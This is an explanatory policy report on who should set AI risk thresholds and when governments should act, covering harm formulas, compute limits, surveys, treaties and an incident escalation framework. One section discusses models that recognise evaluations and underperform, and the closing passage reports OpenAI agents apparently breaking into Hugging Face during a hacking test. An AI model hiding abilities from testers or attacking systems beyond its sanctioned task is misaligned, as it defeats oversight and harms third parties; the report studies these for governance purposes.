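The framework could only specify what a future threshold would look like. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, and modellers would combine the estimates in simulations. A model would cross the threshold if it raised the overall chance of success by more than a ratio fixed in advance, such as two, with the gain concentrated in the stages that now hold attackers back. But a government can learn little from the ratio unless it also knows the unaided chance of success. In the invented example,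 doubling an unaided chance of 0.0001 adds half of what the government will tolerate, while doubling 0.001 would add five times what it will tolerate.

### Automated AI research

AI models that can improve AI models could make every other risk arrive sooner, but there is no single path to harm to quantify. So for this risk, Anterola and colleagues drop the harm formula and look for common ground in what the companies have already written. Their threshold is a model that makes AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months.

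OpenAI's framework refers to a fivefold speed-up sustained for several months, and Anthropic's to twice the expected rate, interpreted as an average over a year. Both imply the same amount of extra progress. A year at double speed yields 12 extra months of progress, as do three months at five times the speed, since 3 × (5 − 1) = 12.

The proposed measure of progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. On Anthropic's own version of the index, Mythos Preview scored 161, and Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, about 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4 but not fast enough to cross the threshold.

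This is the easiest of the three thresholds to apply, but a company could progress at four times the trend for a whole year, gaining 36 extra months' worth of progress, without ever crossing it. Anterola and colleagues add that a developer could delay a release to stay below the line, and that a burst of progress might come from more computing power instead of automation. They respond to the second problem by saying that unusually fast progress may deserve extra precautions whatever its cause.

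### Bayesian networks for cyber risk

The harm model for cyber attacks adds up types of attack as if they were separate, but ransomware attacks often begin with a stolen password. In a January 2026 paper, Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks to account for such connections. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it. When someone enters new evidence about one variable, software recalculates the probabilities of the others.

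The paper's main example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. A diagram links variables such as the AI's command of language and the quality of email filters to whether an employee opens a malicious email.

A smaller version shows the arithmetic. In an experiment by Heiding and colleagues, which Jackson and colleagues cite, automated AI phishing had a click rate of 54%, against 12% for traditional messages. Suppose, using invented figures, that a fifth of phishing messages are AI messages, and that filters let through 30% of those and 10% of the others. The chance that a phishing message gets a click is then (0.2 × 0.3 × 0.54) + (0.8 × 0.1 × 0.12), or about 4.2%. If the AI share rises to half, the chance rises to 8.7%. If the share stays at a fifth but the filters let through only 10% of the AI messages, the chance falls to 2%. The same method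 gives the chance that a clicked message was an AI message, which is 77% in the original case.

A government could set its threshold on the outcome, such as a 6% chance of a click, and see how close the risk is to that threshold and which change would push it over. Jackson and colleagues contrast this with the companies' thresholds, most of which are yes-or-no lines that don't show how close they are to being crossed. OpenAI once proposed a measurable test, a doubling of productivity on key cyber tasks, but later removed it, and Jackson and colleagues could not establish why.

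This method is still a proposal. Jackson and colleagues did not publish a completed network or a numerical threshold, and they say there is no standard way to convert a test score into a probability. The evidence can also be biased, since security firms gain customers by exaggerating phishing. Their workshop review adds that large networks are hard to compute and that experts struggle to supply well-calibrated numbers for them. One sensible check is to give a network the evidence available before a known AI-aided attack and see whether it rates such an attack as likely.

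### Why compute is only a filter

Compute thresholds avoid nearly all this work. Training a standard language model takes roughly six operations per parameter (a number that training adjusts) for every token of training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data therefore needs about 3 × 10^25 operations, above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below the 10^26 that Belfield described. A regulator can check this figure against the number of chips and how long they ran, without anyone building a dangerous test.

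But the harm formula has no term for computation. Training compute affects harm mainly by changing the added chance of success, and the two are only loosely related. Anterola and colleagues report that in the simulated network attacks Folkerts and colleagues ran, raising a model's working budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no change in training compute. Training compute also doesn't reflect how many attackers there are or how well the safeguards work. Governments can reasonably use it to decide which models to test, but they can't use it to conclude that a model below the threshold is safe.

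### Added risk compared with what?

The added chance of success is a form of marginal risk, so its size depends on the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers variously compare their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous model or competitors' models. For its biological threshold, OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021.

If each new model adds 0.00015 to the chance of success compared with the one before, every model passes the invented threshold of 0.0002. But after four releases the total increase is 0.0006, three times the limit. Ziosi and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic, a term they cite from Alaga and Chen.

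A fixed baseline prevents this kind of drift, but if people can already download an equally capable model, blocking a new one may prevent very little harm, even though its risk compared with 2021 is high. A framework could require both comparisons. The comparison with a fixed date before capable AI would show whether total risk has passed the level society agreed to tolerate, and the comparison with models already available would show how much harm a government could prevent by stopping one release.

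### Graded limits and red lines

The thresholds described so far can form a graded system, in which precautions increase with risk. Caputo and colleagues describe tiers running from "acceptable" to "unacceptable", each with responses fixed in advance. In their illustration, an 85% chance of minor harm is acceptable but a 95% chance is not, and a 1% chance of serious harm is acceptable but a 5% chance is not. A developer can move a system to a lower tier by adding safeguards.

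A red line allows no such adjustment, and governments can draw one without agreeing on a tolerable level. Red lines work best for banning particular uses of AI. For example, a state can forbid anyone to let an AI system decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and no one needs to estimate a probability to understand the rule.

Red lines around capabilities are harder to draw, because almost any knowledgeable model gives a little help with almost anything. Anthropic had this problem with its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. According to Anterola and colleagues, the company conceded that "many models already" gave significant help if the threshold was read literally, but said that this reading did not match the risk it had in mind. Someone has to decide how much help is too much, and that requires the same estimates of probability and damage as a graded limit.

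The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open letter that Maria Ressa announced at the UN in September 2025, urged governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. No such agreement seemed to be in force in early December 2026. Negotiators would probably make faster progress on prohibiting uses than on prohibiting capabilities, because they could write down which uses are banned without settling the science first.

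### Are the probabilities just guesses?

Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can compress uncertainty and give a false sense of precision. If estimates of the number of attempts in the invented example ranged from 0.5 to 50 a year, the capability threshold would range from 0.02 down to 0.0002, a hundredfold range that a developer could not use to decide whether to release a model.

A company that sets its threshold at "significant" help, without giving numbers, still makes assumptions about how many attackers there are and how much damage they would do, but outsiders can't check them. With the formula, outsiders can see which estimate affects the result most and debate it.

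How much this helps depends on whether experience can correct the estimates. Cyber attacks happen daily, so bad estimates can be detected. Panels can use structured methods to combine experts' estimates for biological weapons, but they cannot test those estimates against attacks that have never happened. Caputo and colleagues would use numbers where the uncertainty is tolerable, representative scenarios where it is not, and capability limits where scenarios do not work either. On present evidence, that would mean a numerical threshold for cyber attacks and, for now, scenarios for biology. Where the estimates still span a wide range, a government has to choose a point within it, and how cautious to be is a value judgement.

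### What if a model recognises the test?

Recent models increasingly show signs of recognising when they are being evaluated, and a model that recognises this may perform below its real ability. Anterola and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason why Opus 4.6 seemed less helpful than Opus 4.5 in the biology trials. A model that underperforms in this way could score below a threshold that it actually exceeds.

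The problem makes only low scores unreliable, because a model can hide a skill but can't fake one in a well-designed test. Six completed network attacks are therefore good evidence of danger, while zero would be weak evidence of safety. Caputo and colleagues make the general point that capability tests give a lower bound on what a model can do.

Regulators can allow for this by acting early. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice requires a safety margin for tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, but developers often omit it. In the invented example, a government might act when the model raises the chance of production to 0.04 instead of waiting for 0.06. Companies have sometimes acted without proof. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having reached the company's "High" biological threshold, although it said it lacked "definitive evidence".

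A margin is enough only if the hidden ability is small, and nobody knows how much a model might hide. Governments therefore also need evidence from outside the test, such as incident reports and monitoring of how people use the models. This evidence could come in time to correct a threshold for cyber attacks, because minor attacks are likely to come before major ones, but for biological weapons the first clear evidence might be an epidemic.

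## Who should set the thresholds?

When experts' estimates of a risk differ by a factor of a hundred, someone has to choose the threshold for government action. Developers, regulators, scientists, groups of governments and the public all have some claim to set it. They would probably choose differently, because they know different things and answer to different people.

### How older industries divide the work

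*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a study by Behrens and Özcan for the International Center for Future Generations, compared nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. In these industries, a government agency commonly weighs the technology's benefits against its harms and defines how much risk is acceptable. Companies then have to prove that their products are safe enough, and government or third-party inspectors check them repeatedly. Behrens and Özcan found that AI developers mostly did all of this themselves. Since then, the US government has rescinded its 2023 executive order on AI and several American states have passed binding rules, but companies still largely decide how much risk is tolerable.

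Nuclear regulators give the clearest numbers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires operators to show that the chance of damage to a reactor's core is below one in 10,000 per reactor-year, and the chance of a large radioactive release below one in a million. France's limit for reactor failure is ten times stricter, at one in 100,000. A country with 100 reactors, all exactly at the limit, could expect a damaged core about once a century under the American limit and once in a thousand years under the French one. British regulators rely less on numbers. An operator must show that any further cut in risk would cost far more than it is worth, and the regulator judges each plant separately.

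All three countries work under standards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an autonomous body within the UN system. They share these standards but evidently tolerate different levels of risk, so an AI framework could also set a minimum and let countries be stricter. But French nuclear rules cover every reactor in France, while a strict French threshold for AI would do little about a model that a foreign company had already put online for anyone to download.

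Governments also tended to set these limits late. Behrens and Özcan note that the United States introduced safety rules for federal dams in 1978, after several major failures, including the Teton Dam's collapse in 1976.

### What AI experts wanted in 2024

AI experts seem reluctant to let governments alone set the thresholds. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) between mid-September and mid-October 2024. The team, from the University of Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD, invited 268 members of the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 other AI researchers. Of these 379 people, 166 took part and 116 finished.

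| Who should set thresholds? | Average score |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

Panels won by a wide margin, but the statement about them covers only who should take part, not how they would settle a dispute between, say, a company and a ministry. Schuett and colleagues leave how to create such panels to future work. Someone who rejected "governments alone" could also still want governments to make the final decision after hearing everyone else, but the list did not include that option.

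Participants did agree on some conditions. They wanted thresholds that outsiders can verify (1.56, the highest score in the survey), authorities can enforce (1.46) and countries harmonise (1.14). To check whether a model has crossed a threshold, they preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to state bodies (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79).

People from companies were less keen on outside scrutiny. When asked whether a developer should notify an independent public body after a model crosses a capability threshold, they averaged 0.5, against 1.33 for everyone else. They leaned against using training compute to select models for closer study (−0.17), while the others leaned in favour (0.79). The reported company averages are all exact twelfths, which suggests that only about a dozen people from companies answered, so these gaps are weak evidence about the whole industry.

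The sample was also geographically skewed, with 61% of those who gave a location living in the United States, Britain or France. Schuett and colleagues add that asking so much about thresholds may have implied that thresholds are a good idea. The results show what one well-connected group thought in autumn 2024, and views may have changed since.

### Developers

The argument for letting developers set the thresholds is that they know the most about their models. They see a model before anyone else does and employ many of the people who can test it. They can also revise a threshold in days.

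For example, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set "Critical" as its highest cyber level. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at that level, a decision it describes in *Path to Astra* (2026). Two days later it began releasing Astra to selected customers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers was to get the full cyber capabilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

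OpenAI wrote the definition, judged that its own model met it, and chose the response. It deserves some credit for applying its most serious label to a flagship product. But a government that thought the response too weak had no shared threshold to appeal to, and rival developers had no duty to treat similar models the same way.

A company can easily withdraw a commitment, as Anthropic did. In 2025 Schuett and colleagues cited the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as examples of commitments to pause when a company cannot make a model safe enough. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The change has a rationale, since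 a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But it makes the decision to pause depend on rivals' progress as well as the model's danger.

A rule for the whole industry would ease that problem, because a cautious company would lose less ground to its rivals. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a self-regulatory body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American broker-dealers. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX praised the idea (Ramzanali and Lenhart, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, 2026). But unless outsiders controlled the body, companies would still decide how much risk from their own products everyone else should accept.

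Survey participants shared this worry. The statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set scored 1.54, the second-highest of all 98, and the concern that companies may play down risks scored 1.44. Conflicts of interest can also make thresholds stricter. The Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026), an opinion piece in a South African newspaper, reports that some political and technology leaders suspect the biggest AI companies want rules that entrench their dominance. A company that can afford expensive safeguards might welcome a threshold that its smaller rivals can't afford to meet.

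### National and regional regulators

A regulator can bind every developer that sells in its market, whether or not the developer agrees. It also answers to a government that voters can remove.

The EU's AI Act leaves much of the decision to companies. The main number it sets for the most capable models is a compute threshold of 10^25 operations, above which the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The Act does not state how much risk is too much, and its Code of Practice leaves providers to define their own levels. This is close to the shared arrangement in the survey, in which governments would set outer bounds and companies would set the individual thresholds. Participants were almost perfectly neutral about that arrangement.

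The Act also creates a scientific panel of independent experts. Under Article 90, the panel can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It can do so when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic-risk status. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate, but it doesn't have to. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, according to a recital published with the European Commission's *Article 8 Rules of procedure* (2025).

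Under Article 8, the panel's members adopt their rules of procedure by simple majority, but only on a proposal from the panel's Secretariat and with its agreement. The rules must cover voting, "including through silence procedure", in which a proposal passes unless somebody objects before a deadline. The panel must publish the rules and review them at least every two years. The silence procedure is quick, but it is a poor record of expert opinion because members who agreed with a draft look the same as those who didn't read it.

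American states have mostly required companies to disclose their safety practices. According to Tam's survey of the new rules, *United States*, California has since January 2026 required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. A duty to publish lets outsiders see a company's thresholds, but the company still sets them. Several bills in Congress would go further, with compulsory evaluations before release and ways to shut down dangerous systems, but none had become law by November 2026.

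OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) would give the federal government a larger role by strengthening the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests models, as the government's main institution for frontier AI safety. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision critique, objected that the government evaluator could not block a release, and that a deadline would let the developer go ahead if the evaluation ran late. Such an evaluator could report that a model had crossed a threshold, but the developer would still decide whether to release it.

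Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that industry capture and politicians targeting companies they dislike, the usual worries about a stronger regulator, are both worse without one. In June 2026, the US government used emergency export controls to force two Anthropic models offline, based on a security claim whose technical basis was still unclear weeks later. Rasser considers this capture already, because unvalidated private claims determined a public outcome. He wants Congress to create a review agency with its own emergency powers and protection against industry influence.

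Ramzanali and Lenhart also want a new expert agency. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who describe government by executive pressure as less transparent, less accountable and less stable than statutes or ordinary regulation. These are good reasons to prefer an agency with published criteria to a letter from a cabinet secretary, but they give no reason to think an American agency would choose a level of risk that suits Kenya.

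### A scientific panel

Scientists on an independent panel don't have products to sell or elections to win. Radiation safety offers a precedent for letting experts propose limits. The International Commission on Radiological Protection sets guidelines on protecting people from radiation, and national regulators adapt international guidance of this kind to local conditions.

The two international AI assessments have no role in setting thresholds. In its resolution, the General Assembly asked the UN Panel for a summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and the Safety Report makes no policy recommendations. Setting a threshold for intervention means prescribing an action, so neither body could do it without a new mandate.

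Experts could still do most of the preparation by publishing the threshold that would follow from each level of risk a government might accept. In the invented epidemic example, the capability threshold was an added chance of success of 0.0002 because the government would tolerate ten expected deaths a year. With the other figures unchanged, the threshold would be 0.00002 for one death and 0.002 for a hundred. A panel could publish all three thresholds without recommending any of them, and ministers would then have to choose one in public.

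Letting scientists set the thresholds would be harder to defend. Someone who knows how a virus spreads has no special authority to decide how many deaths a useful technology is worth, and citizens can't vote out a panel that gets this wrong. Whoever appoints the panel would also strongly influence the thresholds. Tucker and colleagues have already complained that the UN Panel's priorities might reflect who happens to sit on it, even though the report they were discussing has no legal force.

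### An intergovernmental body

National governments set the wrong threshold, from the world's point of view, when other countries bear much of the harm. A government should act when the probability of a disaster exceeds *C*/*L*, the cost of acting divided by the loss it prevents. Suppose blocking a model costs one twentieth of the loss from the disaster it might cause. A body that counted everyone's interests would block the model once the probability passed one in 20. But if the developer's home country bears the whole cost of blocking and would suffer only a fifth of the loss, a government that counts only its own people will wait until the probability passes one in four. A country that would share the loss and bear none of the cost would want to block the model at any probability above zero.

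Both governments would be serving their own citizens, and neither would choose one in 20. The Mail & Guardian piece makes a similar point about Africa and the wider global South, where most countries use frontier models but don't produce them, and may suffer a disproportionate share of the fraud, cyberattacks and disruption to work. A body in which both kinds of country negotiate could get closer to the right level.

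Many proposals take the IAEA as their model. Belfield suggested an International AI Agency that would harmonise and monitor national rules, backed by a non-proliferation agreement for advanced chips. It would start from domestic rules that use training compute to decide which developers need risk assessments or prior approval. The IAEA is a better precedent for monitoring than for setting limits. It inspects nuclear facilities, but many of its safety standards are not legally binding, and it leaves detailed risk thresholds to national authorities, which is how the French limit came to be ten times stricter than the American one.

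*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a conditional treaty that would give an international body more power. Companies developing AI above a compute threshold would face rigorous oversight, including audits of their models, information security and governance. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were "unacceptable". Governments would agree the compute threshold, but unless they also defined "unacceptable" in advance, the institutes would decide what it means. Voters have the best claim to control that value judgement, and the institutes are technical agencies.

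The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that campaigns against building superhuman AI, goes further still. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) is its draft for the United States and China, which other countries would join later. The draft sets training-size thresholds above which the parties would monitor or prohibit a training run, and it lets the members of an Executive Council change the agreement. A similar text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that many of its numerical thresholds are only guesses that need more study. It adds that such details might belong outside the treaty, just as each country settled the specifics of nuclear inspections with the IAEA separately from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

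It is sensible for any AI treaty to keep its numerical thresholds outside the treaty text, because countries can take years to amend a treaty and better algorithms could make a compute threshold obsolete sooner. But the body that revises the thresholds then holds most of the power, so its voting rules matter as much as the treaty.

Two recent essays by Craig Martin and Michael Kelly defend restraint by agreement. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for both the United States and China. The sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Just Security, 2026), argues that countries can constrain development in ways that they can verify, report and audit. If so, that would answer the common doubt that the other side will keep to a treaty. The parties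 would still need to agree on the level at which the constraint begins, which can't be determined by an audit.

Trager wants an AI body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, with no inspectors and, at first, no treaty. The task force sets standards against money laundering and judges whether governments regulate their banks properly. Leaders of the G7 countries created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. Its membership has since grown from 16 to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. Banks tend to avoid countries on its blacklist, which gives governments a strong reason to comply. The AI body could ban the release of models that pose severe biological risks, and its members could refuse to sell chips or cloud computing to countries that didn't meet its standards.

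This design is appealing for thresholds because it is fast. The Task Force adopted new rules on terrorist finance within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Trager also points out that an outsider can check whether a country has adopted a standard by reading its laws, but it is much harder to check whether a company has stayed below a threshold. For that, Trager would rely on data from the companies that supply computing power and on agreements under which leading developers share information. His model also has a democratic weakness, since most of the 200 jurisdictions that apply the Task Force's standards are not members.

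A body open to every country would be fairer but probably slower. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion piece, describes the UN's attempt to agree rules for cyberspace. A group of government experts first met in 2004 and had agreed 11 voluntary norms by 2015. The next round, in 2016 and 2017, ended in deadlock, and the successor arrangements are still not binding. If an AI threshold took as long as those first norms, and negotiators had begun discussing it at Bletchley in 2023, it would be ready in 2034. The piece nevertheless recommends internationally agreed capability thresholds, with testing before release required for models that cross one. Governments might agree on this sooner than on a ban, because a mistaken threshold would lead only to some unnecessary tests.

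### The public

If the tolerable level of risk is a value judgement, the people who would suffer the harm have a strong claim to make it. The OECD tried to ask them through a public consultation, which Schuett and colleagues describe alongside the expert survey. It ran on the OECD's website from 26 July to 1 October 2024 and included six open-ended questions about thresholds. Anyone could answer after signing in.

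Forty-five people took part. At least three of them had also taken the expert survey, and the questions required some familiarity with the subject. One asked to what extent thresholds based on computing power were appropriate. The answers were often thoughtful. Twenty-six participants argued that compute thresholds should only complement other kinds, and 14 suggested basing thresholds partly on where a model is in use and how many people it reaches. But a group this small, recruited through a blog post, emails and LinkedIn, can't represent the public, so its answers can only add arguments that officials had overlooked.

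A citizens' assembly deals with self-selection by drawing its members by lot. The members hear from experts, question them and deliberate before making recommendations. Ireland used one before its 2018 referendum on abortion, another question that expert evidence alone can't answer. An assembly on AI could consider how many expected deaths a year would justify withholding a useful model. Running one internationally would be much harder, because the organisers would have to decide whether to allocate seats by population or by country, and a few hundred people would have to deliberate in many languages.

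The experts in the 2024 survey were lukewarm about public input. It scored 0.66, the lowest of six possible sources, behind academic institutions (1.43), civil society (1.28), intergovernmental organisations (1.19), AI companies (1.12) and the people most affected (1.04). Some warned that the public often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute much. That is a fair objection to letting an assembly choose between two hacking tests, but a weaker one to asking it how much risk is worth taking, since experts have no special training in that either.

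Governments could also try to infer how much risk the public tolerates from its behaviour, such as the risks people accept when they drive. Survey participants were neutral about this method (−0.02). It is flawed when one country's product endangers people in another, because drivers choose their risk in return for getting somewhere, while a villager who dies in an epidemic that somebody planned with a chatbot never agreed to a risk in return for a benefit.

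### Can experts estimate the risk while governments set the limit?

No candidate has everything the job requires.

| Who decides | Direct access to evidence | Power over developers | Answers to people at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Full, for its own models | Over itself only | Barely |
| National or regional regulator | What the law lets it demand | Strong in its own market | To its own citizens |
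| Scientific panel | Mostly published work | None | No |
| Intergovernmental body | What members and companies share | Through its members | Through governments |
| Citizens' assembly | What organisers present | None | Its members may be among them |

The obvious remedy, splitting the work between experts and governments, breaks down for AI in at least four places. Experts would estimate the likelihood and severity of harm, and governments that answer to voters would decide how much to tolerate. The older industries work roughly this way, and the split would keep scientific judgments separate from political ones.

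The first difficulty is in combining the estimates. Suppose three experts put the yearly chance of some disaster at one in 10, one in 100 and one in 1,000, and the government will tolerate one in 50. The average is about one in 27, which is above the limit and means the government should act, but the median is one in 100, which is below the limit and means it should wait. If the experts choose between average and median, they have made the government's decision for it, perhaps without noticing. Participants in the OECD discussion were worried about hidden value judgements of this kind. Governments should therefore fix the method of combining estimates when they fix the limit, before they know what result it will give.

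A second difficulty is access to evidence. Independent experts can't estimate the risk from a model they haven't examined, and developers control access to unreleased models. A government could set a strict limit and still see few breaches because the developer had shared only its reassuring test results. Nuclear operators also produce their own safety cases, but regulators inspect the plants and can withhold a licence. Splitting the work between experts and governments will do little good unless the experts can examine unreleased models.

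Governments also can't always settle the tolerable level of risk in advance. Under the British nuclear approach, how much risk is acceptable depends on what it would cost to reduce it further, so the regulator needs to know what is technically possible before it can state a limit. Participants in the 2024 survey agreed (0.90) with a version of this rule for AI, under which companies should keep reducing risks in the middle range unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Governments adopting it would have to consult engineers repeatedly, and since most of those engineers work for developers, the companies would regain some of the influence that the split was meant to remove.

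The last breakdown occurs when nobody can produce a usable risk estimate, as with biological weapons. Survey participants were exactly neutral (0.00) on whether a developer should be strictly forbidden to release a model that exceeds a risk threshold, mainly because they distrusted the methods for estimating risk. Without a usable estimate, governments have to use capability thresholds instead. An evaluator who decides that a model may help with three stages of an attack but not a fourth has then in effect decided how much risk the public will bear. This looks like a technical choice, and officials may be glad to treat it as one. A named minister should still have to approve it, giving reasons and a review date, because otherwise no accountable person will have decided how much risk is tolerable.

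## When should governments act?

Once a government has a threshold, it still has to decide how much proof it needs that a model has crossed it. This is the "evidence dilemma" that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI raised earlier. The Safety Report also describes it and stresses the danger of acting too early, because measures based on thin evidence may prove useless or unnecessary.

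According to a study the Panel cites, the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. If that pace continues while a government spends a year studying a model, the newest systems will by then handle tasks three to eight times as long.

### Precaution and its price

The best-known answer to the dilemma is the precautionary principle. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Some campaigners defend a stronger version, under which nobody may release a technology until they have proved it safe.

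The main objection is that the principle ignores the cost of acting. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version rules out every option, including regulation, because every option carries some risk. For example, a government that withholds a model good at finding software flaws keeps it from attackers, but also from the people who repair those flaws. The Rio wording partly avoids the objection because it covers only cost-effective measures. But the government then has to estimate the costs, and must again compare the probability of harm with *C*/*L*.

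The case for precaution is stronger when harm is irreversible. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) draws on the economists Arrow and Fisher, who showed in 1974 that keeping a choice open has a value of its own when an action has uncertain effects and may do permanent damage.

Using invented figures, suppose that a company wants to publish a model's weights. Publication brings a benefit of 10, but there is a one in ten chance that the model is dangerous, in which case publication also does 80 of harm. Publishing now is worth 10 − (0.1 × 80) = 2, so it seems worthwhile. Now suppose that a three-month delay reduces the benefit to 9 but lets testers find out for certain whether the model is dangerous. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, because the company publishes only if the model is safe. If the testers would learn nothing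 in three months, waiting is worth only 9 − 8 = 1, which is less than publishing now, so a delay is worthwhile only if someone uses it to learn more about the risk.

The argument is strongest for published weights, because nobody can recall them. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, though it can't undo harm that users have already done with it.

### Inform, inspect, restrict, suspend

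Governments can address much of the objection about cost by grading their responses. A government can warn other governments and likely targets about a danger, inspect the model, restrict it to vetted users, or suspend it. The invented figures below are for a danger that would do 1,000 units of harm if it were real.

| Response | Total cost | Harm prevented if the danger is real | Worth taking when the chance of danger exceeds |
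|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Inspect | 6 | 200 | 5% |
| Restrict | 46 | 600 | 10% |
| Suspend | 166 | 900 | 40% |

Each percentage is the chance of danger above which a response is better than the next milder one. Suspending the model costs 120 more than restricting it and prevents 300 more harm, so it is better above 120/300, or 40%. A government with only one drastic power can act both too late and too harshly. If it could only suspend the model, it would weigh the full cost of 166 against the 900 in harm prevented, and act above about 18%. It would do nothing at a 15% chance of danger and suspend the model at 25%, although restricting it would have been better in both cases.

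Graded responses can help only if signs of danger appear before a disaster and someone outside the company learns of them in time.

### The incident escalation framework

Gomez and colleagues, most of them from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, published rules in April 2026 for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. An assessor applies eight criteria in order and reaches one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means mobilising other countries, "alert" means sending them information or support, and "discard" means no international response.

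The first two criteria are filters. The assessor first checks whether AI was a cause of the incident and records how certain that is. If AI's role is unclear, the incident stays in the process while people investigate. The assessor then checks whether the incident belongs to an excluded field, such as defence. Gomez and colleagues propose no exclusions, but when they tested the framework they discarded the Israeli military's reported use of AI to select targets because it was military. They would need to settle whether the framework excludes military incidents.

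The third criterion is a set of triggers that apply before anyone has confirmed harm:

- a model has given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- someone has taken the weights of a model that could significantly increase misuse, and nobody has confirmed that the weights are contained;
- the developer cannot confirm that it is able to intervene in, correct or shut down a system or network of agents.

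A "yes" to any one question is enough to escalate an incident. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado explain that in these cases there is little time to intervene and no one can see the whole path to harm. For example, a developer may notice that its model weights have been stolen but not see what the thief does with them. California's Senate Bill 53 nevertheless treats such a theft as a critical safety incident only if it results in harm, such as death or injury.

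Under the fourth criterion, the assessor looks for recent incidents with the same root cause and judges them together, to catch harms that are small individually but large in total. "Recent" means within about 30 days if the incidents share a technical component, 60 days if people used different systems in a similar way, and 90 days if different models behaved similarly.

For the fifth criterion, the assessor checks whether the harm fits a recognised category, such as physical injury or damage to democratic norms, and escalates if the harm reaches level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic") on a five-level scale.

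Less severe incidents can still qualify under the sixth criterion if harm has occurred in two or more countries, or if it is spreading across borders and is either irreversible or impossible to contain without action abroad. The seventh criterion covers incidents that have stopped spreading but have done permanent damage with consequences for other countries. A near miss leads to an alert under the eighth if it could have caused severe harm and the same failure could plausibly affect other developers or countries.

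To judge whether damage is permanent, the assessor considers whether people can stop the harmful process, regain control of the system, restore its technical state and repair the effects on society. Most of the answers are unclear at first, so the assessor starts with the worst estimate that fits the early reports and revises it later. This follows Arrow and Fisher's reasoning, because the assessor can downgrade an incident a week later but can't recover a week lost by underrating it.

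Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten cases. Five were escalated, two led to an alert and three were discarded. The severity scale worked poorly for psychological harm. OpenAI reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors such as psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, but this case reached only level 3. It was escalated because the harm crosses borders, which will always be true, so it would stay escalated indefinitely. Gomez and colleagues suggest escalating such a harm when it rises sharply above an agreed baseline, but none exists yet, so each developer in effect sets its own.

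They also found that developers are usually the first to see a hazard and have the least incentive to report it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Three months later, an attack by OpenAI's agents tested the framework. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers around the world, suffered a break-in between 11 and 13 July 2026 and disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that a swarm of its agents had probably carried out the attack during a test of hacking skills, and moved to contain them. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), published in August, gives OpenAI's account.

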